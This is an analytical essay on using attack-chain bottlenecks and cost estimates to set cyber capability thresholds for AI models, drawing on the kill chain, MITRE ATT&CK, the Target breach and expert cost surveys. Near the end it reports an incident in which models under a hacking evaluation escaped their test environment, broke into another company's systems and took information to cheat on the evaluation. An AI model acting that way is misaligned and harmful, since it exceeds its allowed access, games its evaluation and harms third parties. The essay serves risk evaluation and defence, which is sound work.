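# Using attack-chain bottlenecks to set cyber capability thresholds for AI models

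## What the analysis is for and what it assumes

Attack-chain bottleneck analysis is a method for judging how much an AI model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. An analyst breaks the attack into stages, identifies which ones hold attackers back today, and tests whether the model removes those obstacles. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025) sets out the method, which was developed at Google DeepMind. Like other developers of the most capable models, the company has promised to add safeguards once a model becomes dangerous enough, so it needs a way to tell when that has happened. In its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind described its cyber risk work as a study of how far a model could cut the cost of high-impact attacks, with experts estimating the cost of each step.

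### An intrusion in seven stages

In an intrusion, an attacker gets past a boundary the victim relies on, establishes a presence inside, and works towards a goal such as stealing or destroying data. In *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (2011), Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin of the American defence company Lockheed Martin divided an intrusion into seven stages, now known as the cyber kill chain. They took the idea from US military targeting doctrine, where a "kill chain" runs from finding a target to assessing the damage. It is called a chain because a failure at any one step interrupts the whole process.

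In late 2013, for example, thieves took some 40 million payment card accounts and the personal details of up to 70 million customers from the American retailer Target. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) describes the breach stage by stage. Committee staff worked from press reports and outside experts' analyses before Target had finished its own investigation, so parts of the account are informed guesses.

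*Reconnaissance* means choosing and researching a target. The thieves may have found Target's suppliers through simple web searches. One supplier was Fazio Mechanical Services, a small refrigeration contractor in Pennsylvania with remote access to Target's network. *Weaponization* means packing malicious code into something that can be delivered, here probably an email attachment. *Delivery* means getting that package to the victim. Infected emails reached Fazio at least two months before the breach, and the thieves stole Fazio's login details for Target's network. *Exploitation* means running the attacker's code. On Target's tills, the code copied card data as customers paid.

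*Installation* gives the attacker a lasting foothold. The thieves kept theirs while they moved from the systems Fazio could reach to the ones that handled card data. How they did this was still unclear when the Senate staff wrote their report. *Command and control* is the connection back to the attacker, who can now direct the intrusion from outside. The thieves had access to Target's internal network for over a month. In the last stage, *actions on objectives*, the attacker does what they came to do. During two weeks in December, the thieves sent the stolen data to outside servers, at least one of them in Russia.

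The Target breach doesn't fit the stages exactly. It consisted of two intrusions, one at Fazio and one at Target, and the Senate staff classify the thieves' movement through Target's network as installation, whereas Hutchins and colleagues would have classified it as actions on objectives. Defenders can tolerate this ambiguity, but it makes it harder to assign a cost to each stage, because the cost depends on where the stage begins and ends.

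Hutchins and colleagues at Lockheed Martin had a different purpose, which was to show defenders that they had more chances to stop an attack than they thought. An attacker must get through all seven stages, so blocking any one of them is enough. Target, for example, had several chances. Its security software raised alerts each time the thieves installed the malware that would carry the data out, but its security team did not react. Hutchins and colleagues also argued that intruders reuse tools and infrastructure because starting afresh each time would cost too much, so a defender who learns to recognise the reused parts can force them to rebuild the entire operation.

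### ATT&CK, a finer catalogue

MITRE ATT&CK covers the same ground in much more detail. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, created it in 2013 for exercises in which one team imitated known attackers inside a monitored part of MITRE's own network and another tried to catch them (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018, *MITRE ATT&CK®*). The catalogue sorts attackers' behaviour into tactics, which are the reasons for their actions, and techniques, which are the ways they carry them out. For example, an attacker's tactic may be to gain access to credentials, such as passwords, and the technique may be to copy them out of a computer that holds them (MITRE, *Frequently Asked Questions*).

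The first public release, in 2015, had 96 techniques under 9 tactics. The current version for company networks has 227 techniques under 15 tactics, according to MITRE's *Updates* for October 2026. Older sources give 14 tactics because they predate MITRE's *Updates* for April 2026, which split Defense Evasion in two.

An intruder has to complete every stage of the kill chain in a fixed order, whereas ATT&CK's tactics are unordered and an intrusion may involve only some of them, since attackers change their immediate goals as they go. Strom and colleagues consider the kill chain useful for understanding an attacker's overall progress but too coarse to show individual actions or which defence would stop them. They also warn against treating ATT&CK as a checklist.

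Both frameworks were designed for defenders, not for rating AI models. *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI* (Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa, 2025) notes that the designers of the established frameworks did not have attackers with AI in mind. ATT&CK has begun to cover such attackers, and its October 2026 release added AI-enabled techniques and an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. But it is still a record of what attackers do, drawn largely from publicly reported incidents. Neither framework records how long a step takes or how many people could carry it out, which is what someone rating an AI model most needs to know.

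### What a capability threshold does

A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer has committed to adding safeguards or holding the model back. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, compares capability thresholds with three alternatives. A threshold based on the computing power used in training is easy to measure, but more computing power doesn't always mean more danger. A risk threshold, set as a likelihood or severity of harm, measures the right thing, but developers have trouble estimating it reliably. An outcome threshold ties the decision to particular disaster scenarios, which someone has to make realistic and complete. Capability thresholds are a compromise between being easy to measure and being relevant to the danger, and they have become the most common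 kind for cyber risk.

Google's formal thresholds are its Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), which its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm by some foreseeable route. When a model reaches a CCL for misuse, Google commits to building and testing safeguards and to writing a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body must agree before the model goes to outside users. The framework also recommends a level of security for the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because someone who stole them could remove the safeguards.

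Google also sets an alert threshold below each CCL to warn that a model might reach the CCL before the next full assessment. Crossing it starts an investigation, after which Google may add new safeguards or, if it decides the danger is still distant, raise the alert threshold.

Developers need a threshold for deciding whether a model can be released with the safeguards it has. Testing produces dozens of results, some alarming and some reassuring, and a developer that hasn't decided beforehand which ones count will have to decide with a finished product waiting to be released. A threshold written in advance, as one number or one sentence, makes that decision harder to fudge and gives outsiders a standard to hold the company to.

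A threshold only works if people can apply it. Google's cyber Critical Capability Level (CCL) depends on whether a model gives "sufficient uplift" with high-impact attacks, where uplift means how much more an attacker can do with the model than without it. Other companies use "significant" or "material" instead of "sufficient". The Frontier Model Forum concedes that such words leave each developer to judge how much uplift is too much.

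### Why a hacking score does not settle it

Developers test models' hacking ability with sets of capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges and report the share solved. In each challenge, the model must break into a contained practice system and prove it by finding a hidden string.

That share and the threshold measure different things. Rodriguez and colleagues give the example of a high score in reverse engineering, the skill of working out what a program does without its source code. A defender who sees the score still doesn't know what to buy or change. A developer still doesn't know whether to release the model, because attackers may already have plenty of that skill. The exercise may also be far simpler than a real attack, with one target instead of a whole company network.

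A low score doesn't show that a model is safe, either. Rodriguez and colleagues found that existing tests concentrate on exploiting vulnerabilities and often neglect other parts of an attack, such as evading detection and keeping a foothold. A model could help an attacker greatly with those parts without earning a point. To cover more of the attack, they picked 50 unpublished challenges from the library of Pattern Labs, an outside company, and gave them to Gemini 2.0 Flash, then an experimental Google model. It solved 11. How worrying that result is depends on what those solutions would have saved a real attacker.

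### The cost collapse argument

Rodriguez and colleagues therefore propose looking at cost, by which they mean time and expertise as well as money. They argue that the main danger of advanced AI in this field is that it sharply lowers the cost of attack stages that used to be slow, expensive or dependent on rare skill. They call this the cost collapse argument.

The analysis starts from the observation that sophisticated attacks have always taken a lot of effort. Attackers had to find new vulnerabilities, write code to exploit them and deceive well-chosen employees, so complex attacks were mostly the work of well-resourced groups. That difficulty protected potential targets. Discovering a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, can take an expert months. If a model does part of that work, targets are less protected even though their defences are no weaker. Rodriguez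 and colleagues therefore suggest tracking the fall in the cost of attacks as statisticians track inflation, by choosing a basket of typical attacks and estimating their cost again as models improve.

This analysis is useful because it explains why the same model skill can matter a great deal at one stage of an attack and hardly at all at another. The malware on Target's tills was a tailored version of a product that sold on criminal forums for between $1,800 and $2,300. A model that could write such malware from scratch might look impressive in a test, but it would have saved the thieves only about that amount, plus whatever they spent on tailoring.

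The same malware also shows that expert judgments of difficulty can be unreliable. Senate Commerce Committee staff note that a director at the security company McAfee called it "absolutely unsophisticated and uninteresting", while a senior official at the Department of Homeland Security called it "incredibly sophisticated".

The cost collapse argument depends largely on whether cost is what holds attackers back. A stage can be cheap and still be the binding constraint, the one whose difficulty decides whether the attack happens. The infected emails sent to Fazio can't have cost much, but the theft required some way in. Other limits lie outside the seven stages of the kill chain. The Target thieves had to find buyers and sell the cards before the banks cancelled them, and they risked arrest. Defenders can also use the same models to push the cost of attacking back up. Google gives the potential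 for automated defence as one reason for not recommending still tighter security at its cyber CCL. The argument is a good reason to measure costs, but it doesn't show how many more attacks a given fall in cost would produce.

Making attacks easier or less expensive can also have two different effects. Capability uplift means that more people can attack, including groups that could not have carried out the Target theft before. With throughput uplift, the same people attack more, as if the original thieves had been able to work on ten retailers at once. In 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues judged that the models available then mainly added speed and scale. They also list autonomous systems as a risk. These blur the distinction, because someone who starts a capable enough system may need neither the skill nor the time to carry out the attack themselves.

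Cost is better suited to measuring throughput than capability. Saving an expert forty hours is a clear gain, but a beginner who would never have finished has no original cost against which to measure a saving. The Frontier Model Forum lists a related open question about how to compare many novices who each become somewhat more dangerous with a single actor who gains enough capability for one very large attack. Most developers' thresholds focus on low-skilled attackers, even though skilled, well-resourced attackers may be able to do the most harm.

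### The four steps

The argument leads to a four-step method. First, the analysts choose a set of representative attacks; the 2025 version has seven types, including phishing and denial of service. Second, they identify the bottlenecks in each attack, which are the stages that limit attackers (in their expert survey, any stage that takes at least 10% of an attack's estimated resources). Third, they find or build tests that imitate those stages. Fourth, they run a model through the tests and combine the results into a "cost differential score", which is higher for models that could do more to change the economics of attack.

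The final step adds up the savings from each stage, which fits poorly with the kill chain. An attacker who saves a week on reconnaissance and a week on weaponization has saved two weeks, but the kill chain rests on the observation that one broken link stops the attack, whatever the intruder achieved elsewhere. Hutchins and colleagues give the example of an intruder who has a new zero-day exploit but fails because the defenders recognise the tools from a previous intrusion. The two weeks are a real saving for an attacker who would have succeeded anyway. They don't help an attacker who still can't get past the sixth stage, so a total that includes them overstates the danger. The total can also understate the danger, because a model that supplies only the missing link might save a few hours' work, barely changing the total, and still turn a failed attack into a successful one.

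## Choosing the attackers, the attacks and the stages

The bottleneck in an attack depends on the attacker. A beginner, a ransomware gang and an intelligence service might all attack the same hospital, but each would get stuck at a different stage. So before measuring anything, an analyst has to choose which attackers and attacks to study, and how finely to divide the attacks into stages.

### Who is attacking

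*Hacking with AI* (2024), a report from DFRLab at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, was an early attempt to distinguish between types of attacker. It grouped the 14 tactics that ATT&CK then had into five phases: reconnaissance, gaining access, extending that access through the network, impact, and evading defences. For each phase, it assessed separately whether generative AI made skilled attackers better and whether it enabled people who couldn't have carried out that phase before.

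DFRLab expected criminals with few resources to gain most from help with reconnaissance, because a model that gathers and summarises public information would let them target more organisations. State attackers usually know their targets and already have the tools. DFRLab reached a similar conclusion about phishing. In two studies, people fell for emails from language models less often than for emails from human experts, so experts had little reason to switch, but beginners and people writing in a foreign language did. By contrast, DFRLab expected skilled groups to benefit more if models became good at finding unknown software flaws, since weaker attackers mostly rely on deception and on known flaws that the victim hasn't patched.

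DFRLab also ran a small experiment in June 2023. Four people, three of whom had never written code, worked through hacking exercises with either ChatGPT or a search engine. ChatGPT could help beginners produce working commands faster, but they were poorly equipped to notice its mistakes. No list of attack stages includes this weakness, though it would affect every stage.

DFRLab's findings about what models can do are out of date. In 2024 it saw no sign that language models were better than existing tools at finding vulnerabilities. In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos. According to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* (2026), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Mythos found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser without human direction. But DFRLab's practice of asking about each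 phase separately for skilled attackers and for newcomers is still a good one.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) give a more detailed version in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a study led by the research group SaferAI. They use a five-level scale from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which runs from amateur attempts to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. In their amateur phishing scenario, the attacker never has to move through a network, so that step can't be the bottleneck. The estimated gain from AI comes from researching victims and writing personalised emails. In a scenario where a far more capable group sabotages a large infrastructure site, the obstacle is building sophisticated exploits. The estimates rest on the assumption that the models of 2025 couldn't help much with those and that better ones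 would.

These estimates are weak evidence of how large the gains are, because for eight of the nine scenarios they came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the researchers prompted to answer as five imaginary experts. One human expert checked for implausible values. The estimates are more useful for illustrating how the hardest part of an attack depends on the attacker. Across the nine scenarios, Murray and colleagues found no general tendency for AI to help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse.

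Attackers differ in motive as well as skill. In January 2024 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) sorted them into three classes, rating the intent of states and organised crime as high and that of less skilled hackers as opportunistic. An opportunist who meets a difficult stage can try another target. An intelligence service that wants a particular ministry's files will keep working on that stage, so an obstacle that prevents an opportunist's attack only delays the intelligence service.

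It therefore makes little sense to speak of "the bottleneck" in an attack without naming the attacker. CSIS, in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), uses the image of a ladder: everyone arrives with some rungs already in place, such as money, staff or expertise, and a model adds some of the missing ones. CSIS wants an evaluation to report six things:

- the harmful outcome and the point at which it becomes possible
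- the attacker, and what that attacker already has
- the bottleneck that the model removes or weakens
- the resulting change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise
- the human work and physical limits that remain
- whether the same ability also helps defenders

Many developers describe the attacker vaguely or not at all. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reviewed the safety policies of twelve developers as they stood in April 2026. Five didn't describe a cyber attacker. Magic gave the most specific description, a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Others wrote only "low-skilled" or "well-resourced".

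Vague labels like these make tests hard to design. Zhang asks whether a tester should give a model five attempts at a task or a hundred, which depends on how much time and money the attacker has. Zhang proposes describing every attacker by six attributes before testing starts: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. RAND's second level is a concrete example, describing one person who is proficient in information security and has a few weeks, up to $10,000 and their own equipment.

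Rodriguez and colleagues list bottlenecks for each type of attack without saying which attackers face them. They specify an attacker only when they ask experts to estimate the cost of thirteen historical attacks, and that attacker is a median-skilled security expert at Google. A beginner might never get past a stage that this expert finishes in an afternoon.

### Limits outside the chain

Sometimes the obstacle lies outside the attack chain. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) found no surge in phishing after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, even though any scammer could now get fluent emails for free. The FBI saw no notable rise in reports in 2023. The non-profit Anti-Phishing Working Group saw attacks rise until March 2023 and then drop suddenly, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a service that gave away internet domain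 names.

If losing free domain names cut phishing that sharply, writing the emails probably wasn't the bottleneck. Lukošiūtė and Swanda allow for another explanation, that criminals were slow to adopt the new tools, and their figures end too early to rule it out. Still, the episode is a reason not to choose a stage to test just because models are good at it.

Choosing victims can also be a bottleneck. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite Cormac Herley's argument that scammers make their emails implausible on purpose, so that only the most susceptible people reply. These scammers lack an easy way to avoid people who will never pay, and a model that wrote more convincing emails might make that problem worse.

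Criminals get paid at different points in an attack. The Target thieves still had cards to sell when the attack was over, but others sell much earlier. One of Murray and colleagues' scenarios follows an initial access broker, someone who steals login details and sells them on an online marketplace. Breaking in takes skill from the broker, but the ransomware gang that buys the details only pays for access, so a model that made break-ins easier would save the gang only part of the price. Murray and colleagues modelled the broker's work in some depth but had to rely on rougher assumptions about how often buyers use the stolen details successfully and how much damage they do.

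Fear of being caught also holds attackers back. In Murray and colleagues' results, extra attempts per attacker were never the largest source of added risk, and one reason the simulated experts gave was that more attempts would attract more police attention. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) gives reason to think this restraint could weaken. Investigators identify attackers partly by the malware and tools they reuse, but an AI system could invent new exploits for each attack without revealing the attackers' habits. That would also weaken the defence Hutchins and colleagues proposed, which relies on such reuse.

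A test of one stage can't measure any of these limits, so an analyst can only state assumptions about them. A model that does well in every test may still make little difference to an attacker who can't sell what they steal.

### A basket of seven attacks

Rodriguez and colleagues chose their attacks from three main bodies of evidence. The first was a catalogue by Google's Threat Intelligence Group of over 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. The others were detailed breach reconstructions by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, and a CSIS database of significant cyber incidents.

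The 12,000 cases are attempts to use a model, and many were far from an attack. Some of the published examples are clearly malicious, such as automating the theft of data from compromised email accounts. Others are as mild as brainstorming a publicity campaign or asking about web programming. Rodriguez and colleagues describe the misuse data as Gemini activity by known "advanced persistent threat" groups from more than 20 countries. These are skilled, patient teams that often work for governments. The data therefore wouldn't include amateurs or anyone using another company's model.

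From this material, the researchers selected attacks by how common they are, how much damage they can do, and how likely they are to benefit from AI. They don't say how much each criterion counted. The last criterion makes this basket of attacks different from the inflation basket that inspired it. Statisticians weight goods by what people actually buy, whereas the researchers favoured attacks they already expected to benefit from AI. That is sensible for an early warning, but an average over the basket would probably overstate the effect of AI on cyberattacks in general.

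The selection produced seven types. For each of them except cross-site scripting, Rodriguez and colleagues list candidate bottlenecks drawn from the Mandiant data.

| Attack type | What the name refers to | Example | Candidate bottlenecks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | A technique: deceiving a person | Democratic National Committee email leak, 2016 | Learning about the target; preparing the malicious file or link; getting it to the target |
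| Malware | A tool: harmful software | WannaCry, 2017 | Developing it; avoiding detection; spreading it; keeping it in place; communicating with it covertly |
| Denial of service | A goal: making a service unavailable | Dyn, 2016 | Generating enough traffic; getting past protections; keeping going; hiding the source |
| Man-in-the-middle | A technique: intercepting communications | Superfish, 2015 | Getting between the two parties; reading encrypted traffic; altering it unnoticed |
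| SQL injection | A flaw in how a website handles database queries | TalkTalk, 2015 | Finding the flaw; getting past filters; handling complex cases |
| Zero-day attack | A flaw unknown to the software's maker | Stuxnet, 2010 | Finding the flaw; building a reliable exploit; acting before a patch; keeping the secret; choosing targets |
| Cross-site scripting | A flaw that lets an attacker insert code into a web page | Roundcube, 2024 | None listed |

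The seven types are different sorts of thing, as the second column shows, and one attack can belong to several. The Target breach began with phishing and ended with malware on the tills. Rodriguez and colleagues list a ransomware attack on the lender LoanDepot under phishing, although ransomware is malware. Their list of techniques to test also includes man-in-the-middle and cross-site scripting as ways of completing one stage, delivery, and SQL injection as a way of completing another, exploitation. Murray and colleagues started from the same seven types but objected that the types don't capture the full sequence of events, since phishing is only one step of an attack.

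Because the attack types overlap, a total over all seven would count some savings more than once. If a model gets better at deceiving employees, for example, the saving applies both to phishing and to any malware attack that starts with a deceptive email.

Rodriguez and colleagues summarise their results in a heat map with the seven stages across the top and the attack types down the side. Each cell is shaded by how much a model might cut the cost of that stage of the attack. There are only six rows because cross-site scripting is missing, and they don't explain why. The map also has a cell for every stage of a denial-of-service attack, although an attacker can overwhelm a website without getting inside it.

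Murray and colleagues tried to choose a better set of scenarios by building each one from an attacker, a target and a method. They dropped unrealistic combinations, such as amateurs attacking critical infrastructure, along with near-duplicates and cases where they expected AI to make no real difference. They favoured attacks with a long record. Nine scenarios remained, including two pairs that differ only in the size of the victim. They included these pairs to see whether AI lets the same attackers move up to bigger and better-defended targets.

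This is a clear improvement because every scenario has a defined attacker and target, but it also means that each scenario covers less of the risk. Murray and colleagues often had to narrow a scenario further to make their estimates more accurate, and they acknowledge that covering much more of the risk would take many more risk models.

### How finely to divide an attack

The seven-stage chain is a common way to divide an attack, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adapted its diagram from Rodriguez and colleagues' version. But a stage can contain very different work. For exploitation, Rodriguez and colleagues list eight techniques, ranging from attacks on weak cryptography to attacks on a program's memory. A model might be very good at one of these and very poor at another, and a single score for the stage would hide the difference.

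DFRLab's five phases are coarser still. Its "gaining access" phase includes both phishing and the discovery of unknown flaws. The researchers expected weaker attackers to gain most in phishing and skilled attackers to gain most in finding unknown flaws, so they had to discuss the two separately to say anything useful.

A finer list also makes gaps easier to see. Lukošiūtė and Swanda sorted 100 test questions for AI assistants by ATT&CK tactic and counted none on initial access, lateral movement (getting from one machine to another) or resource development, which includes acquiring things like domain names. The kill chain has no separate stage for resource development, even though it may have been the bottleneck for phishing in 2023.

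Murray and colleagues chose ATT&CK because its longer list of tactics can describe both a simple attack by an amateur and a complicated one by a state. But that detail requires many estimates. For one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company, each expert had to estimate ten quantities at five levels of AI ability. That meant giving 50 best guesses, with ranges and reasons, and then revising them in a second round. Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. Doing the same for every scenario would have required thousands of estimates over weeks or months, so they used a language model for the rest.

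They also saved effort by leaving out any tactic whose failure wouldn't clearly end the attack, and by asking for one overall probability of success when an attacker uses a tactic several times, as often happens with lateral movement. In some scenarios they assumed that reconnaissance always succeeds and reflected its quality in later stages, for example in how many people click on a phishing email. This is reasonable for estimating whether the whole attack works, but it makes it harder to tell which stage AI has made easier, because better reconnaissance then looks like better phishing.

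More detail does not always improve accuracy. Murray and colleagues split a tactic into techniques only if the techniques were essential to the scenario and tested different AI abilities, and they left it whole if success was already very likely. For state attackers, they often kept to the broad tactic because outsiders don't know which methods such groups would use, so a longer list would only have added guesses. It seems right to do the same, starting with the broad stages and splitting one when there is both a reason to expect different results and some evidence for estimating them.

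In its February 2026 report, the Frontier Model Forum lets developers choose the scheme and mentions both the kill chain and ATT&CK. In the PDF, it says that companies should set out clear kill chains, but in the web version it says only that they often do. In both versions, it asks for written assumptions about the tools, skills and resources an attack requires, how capable the attacker is, and which vulnerabilities and intentions are in scope.

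The Forum also tells developers to look for stages where AI help would be necessary or a significant advantage. This criterion would also identify binding constraints that fall below Google DeepMind's 10% cost-share threshold.

### Attacks without a precedent

A set of past attacks might miss attacks that only AI makes possible. Zhang makes a similar criticism of the kill chain and ATT&CK, arguing that a developer about to release a model has to consider people who haven't attacked anyone yet.

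Murray and colleagues concede that their method works poorly here. If AI let amateurs attack the control systems of a uranium processing plant, no percentage increase could describe the change, because the number of such attacks today is presumably zero. Someone would have to guess the new number directly. Murray and colleagues say that analysts would need a different method for an attack that nobody has thought of. Google DeepMind's measure of cost savings has the same problem.

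Rodriguez and colleagues reply that the basket is meant to change. They say it reflects "current and anticipated" methods, and promise to keep updating the attacks, bottlenecks and tests as misuse and models develop.

Starting from known attacks has decent support. In May 2025 the NCSC forecast that until 2027 AI would mostly make existing techniques more effective and more common, without creating new kinds of attack. In 2026, even after Claude Mythos was announced, CSIS similarly held that the urgent problem was AI speeding up methods attackers already used. Mythos fits this view, because zero-day attacks were in the basket of attacks from the start and Mythos changed how much expert labour they required.

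A basket updated from recorded incidents will include a new attack only after someone has suffered it, but a developer needs the test before releasing a model. This lag could be a serious problem because attackers' use of AI changes quickly. The share of malicious users whom Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56% between two halves of a single year. Each update also makes new models harder to compare with old ones, unless the developer runs at least one model through both versions of the basket.

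An incident in July 2026 suggests that the larger gap may be in the list of attackers. OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing an internal hacking evaluation had escaped their test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. According to CSIS, the models exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, gained higher privileges, moved between systems and took information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. ATT&CK already covers those steps, and the attack would fit the basket's zero-day type. But the attackers were models acting without instructions to attack anyone. Analysts who considered only human criminals would have wrongly expected the need to sell stolen goods and the fear of arrest to limit the attack.

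## Estimating what each stage costs an attacker

Attackers don't publish what they spend, so analysts have to estimate the cost of each stage of an attack. One way is to list everything the attacker needs and price each item. Another is to ask people who break into systems for a living how long the work would take. A group in Norway tried the first method, and Google DeepMind researchers used the second some years later.

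### Pricing the kill chain

Attempts to mark the hard parts of an attack go back at least to 1998, when the computer scientist Catherine Meadows drew attacks as a series of stages and coloured each stage by its assumed difficulty. Attack trees, which Bruce Schneier described in 1999, added prices. An attack tree puts the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it on branches below, so an analyst who knows the price of each branch can find the cheapest attack. *Breaking the Cyber Kill Chain by Modelling Resource Costs* (Haga, Meland and Sindre, 2020) attached trees of this kind to the seven stages of the kill chain.

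For each stage, the analyst draws a small tree that lists the resources the stage requires, such as skills, equipment or a bribed employee, and the alternative ways of getting each one. The analyst gives every alternative a lowest price, a highest price and a confidence between 0 and 1. An attacker needs all the resources but only one alternative for each, so the minimum cost of the attack is the sum of the cheapest alternatives across all seven stages, and the maximum is the sum of the most expensive ones. Confidence in the total is the product of the confidence in each resource, so it falls quickly as the number of resources grows. With ten resources at 0.9 each, it is only about 0.35.

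The worked example is an attack on the electronic chart system that shows a ship's crew where they are. To study the system, the attacker can buy a unit for $10,000 to $30,000 or use cheaper software. Delivery stands out because the system isn't connected to the internet, so someone has to get onto the ship's bridge or bribe a person already there. Haga and colleagues made these price estimates themselves, and they used the model because historical data about attacks on new technology is scarce.

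They also found that an attack's total cost is a poor guide to who might carry it out. At first they matched the cost to the attacker's wealth, but the wealthiest attacker isn't always the most likely one. Their software now excludes types of attacker that lack the necessary money, time, technical skill, willingness to break the law, or inside access, so even a wealthy attacker can be ruled out.

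Haga and colleagues recommend the model for specific attacks with few resources, and advise against using it where an attacker has many different routes. This supports estimating the cost of particular attacks, as Google DeepMind's survey did, instead of broad types like "phishing" or "malware".

### The survey

Rodriguez and colleagues chose thirteen high-impact attacks since 2010, including Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iran's nuclear enrichment plant, and SolarWinds, an espionage campaign that reached its victims through tampered software updates. Ten offensive security experts, all from Google, estimated how many human-days of work and how much money each stage would have taken an attacker with the skill of a median Google expert and no help from AI. They gave their estimates as ranges. Two experts reviewed each of seven cases and one expert reviewed each of the other six, followed by a consensus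 round.

The researchers then converted the human-days into dollars using a salary of $500,000, presumably per year, and calculated each stage's share of the attack's total cost. They call a stage a bottleneck if it accounts for at least 10% of the total. The last column of the table shows the dollar averages converted back into one expert's time, assuming the salary is annual and all the cost is labour.

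| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average cost share | Average cost | Weeks of one expert's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 35.94% | $206,700 | 21 |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.20% | $44,800 | 5 |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.60% | $525,000 | 55 |
| Actions on objectives, without SolarWinds | not given | 11.00% | $16,500 | 2 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.82% | $19,300 | 2 |
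| Delivery | 4 | 8.30% | $15,800 | 2 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.40% | $17,300 | 2 |
| Installation | 2 | 3.20% | $8,300 | 1 |

By these estimates, more than half the cost of an average attack comes before delivery, in studying the target and preparing the malicious code. In major data breaches, however, the bottlenecks were spread more evenly across the stages.

### What the averages cover

The survey found 34 bottlenecks in thirteen attacks, or about 2.6 each. Rodriguez and colleagues describe the averages as covering only the attacks in which a stage was a bottleneck. That can't be right, because every average would then be at least 10%, and four are lower. The seven shares also add up to about 100%, as expected if each average covered all thirteen attacks.

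If so, the averages understate how much a stage matters in the attacks where it is a bottleneck. Weaponization averaged 35.94% of the total cost over thirteen attacks, including four in which it took less than 10%, so it must have averaged between 47% and 52% in the other nine. The same calculation gives reconnaissance an average of between 27% and 36% in the seven attacks where it was a bottleneck. Because a stage's share of the total cost limits how much a model can save there, a model that made weaponization much cheaper could save up to about half the cost of those nine attacks on average, but less than 10% of the cost of the other four.

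Including SolarWinds raises the average cost of the actions-on-objectives stage from $16,500 to $525,000. If the averages cover all thirteen attacks, that stage of SolarWinds cost about $6.6 million, or thirteen years of a Google expert's salary, and made up about 97% of the attack's total cost.

The average share rises much less, from 11% to 17.6%, because a stage can't account for more than 100% of an attack's cost, however expensive the attack is. Averaging shares weights every attack equally, so the most expensive attack doesn't dominate as it does when averaging dollars. Actions on objectives therefore ranks third by average share but first by average cost. Rodriguez and colleagues report that weaponization and reconnaissance took the most resources, which is true of the shares but true of the dollar figures only if SolarWinds is excluded.

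Shares seem better for showing how attackers generally divide their effort. Dollars would be better for studying the rare, very large operations that might do the most damage, but one case is not enough to describe them. The 11% figure is hard to compare with the rest of the table because the other stages' averages still include SolarWinds. Leaving SolarWinds out of every average would raise weaponization to nearly 39%.

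### Three meanings of "bottleneck"

The 10% rule appears in an appendix. In the main text, Rodriguez and colleagues define a bottleneck as a stage with "significant hurdles for the attacker, increasing the defender's disruption opportunity". The two definitions give the word three meanings: a stage with a large share of the attack's cost, a binding constraint that decides whether the attack happens at all, or a good place for a defender to intervene. A stage may fit all three meanings or only some of them.

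Their own lists of candidate bottlenecks show the difference. The malware list includes keeping the malware in place and communicating with it covertly. These tasks belong mainly to installation and command and control, the two stages that were least often bottlenecks in the survey. Both findings can be correct, because hiding malware may take a skilled attacker only a few days, yet failing to hide it may ruin the whole operation.

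The stages with the largest cost shares are often the hardest for a defender to reach. Weaponization and much of reconnaissance happen on the attacker's computers, where the victim can't see them. Installation has the smallest cost share in the survey, but it happens inside the victim's network. Target didn't act on the alerts it received during installation, when a prompt response could have stopped the theft.

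Haga and colleagues point out that a defender has to make only one necessary resource, at any stage, too expensive for the attacker. Eight security professionals who tried their software found it especially interesting that removing one resource would stop the entire attack, though some added that many resources are impossible to take away. A defender should therefore look for a resource that the attacker needs and the defender can control, even if it costs the attacker very little.

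Freenom's free domain names were probably a resource of this kind for phishing. A cost survey would have put their share of attackers' costs at zero, but phishing seems to have fallen sharply because attackers lost access to them.

### How a cheap stage can decide the outcome

Suppose an attack takes 100 days of work: 30 for reconnaissance, 60 for weaponization, 2 for delivery and 8 for the other four stages together. Under the 10% rule, reconnaissance and weaponization are the bottlenecks. Suppose also that every stage works reliably except delivery, which gets past the victim's defences one time in twenty. After a failure the victim is on guard, so the attacker can't try again.

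A model that halves the work of reconnaissance and weaponization saves 45 days, but an attacker who wants a particular victim's files will still fail nineteen times out of twenty. Another model might save no time but raise the success rate of delivery to one in ten. This would double the attacker's chances, but a measure of time saved would show no effect.

By contrast, an opportunist who will attack anyone can attack about 1.8 times as many victims if each attempt takes 55 days instead of 100, and can expect about 1.8 times as many successes. For this attacker, the model that saves time is nearly as useful as the one that improves delivery. How well cost share measures an obstacle therefore depends on what the attacker wants.

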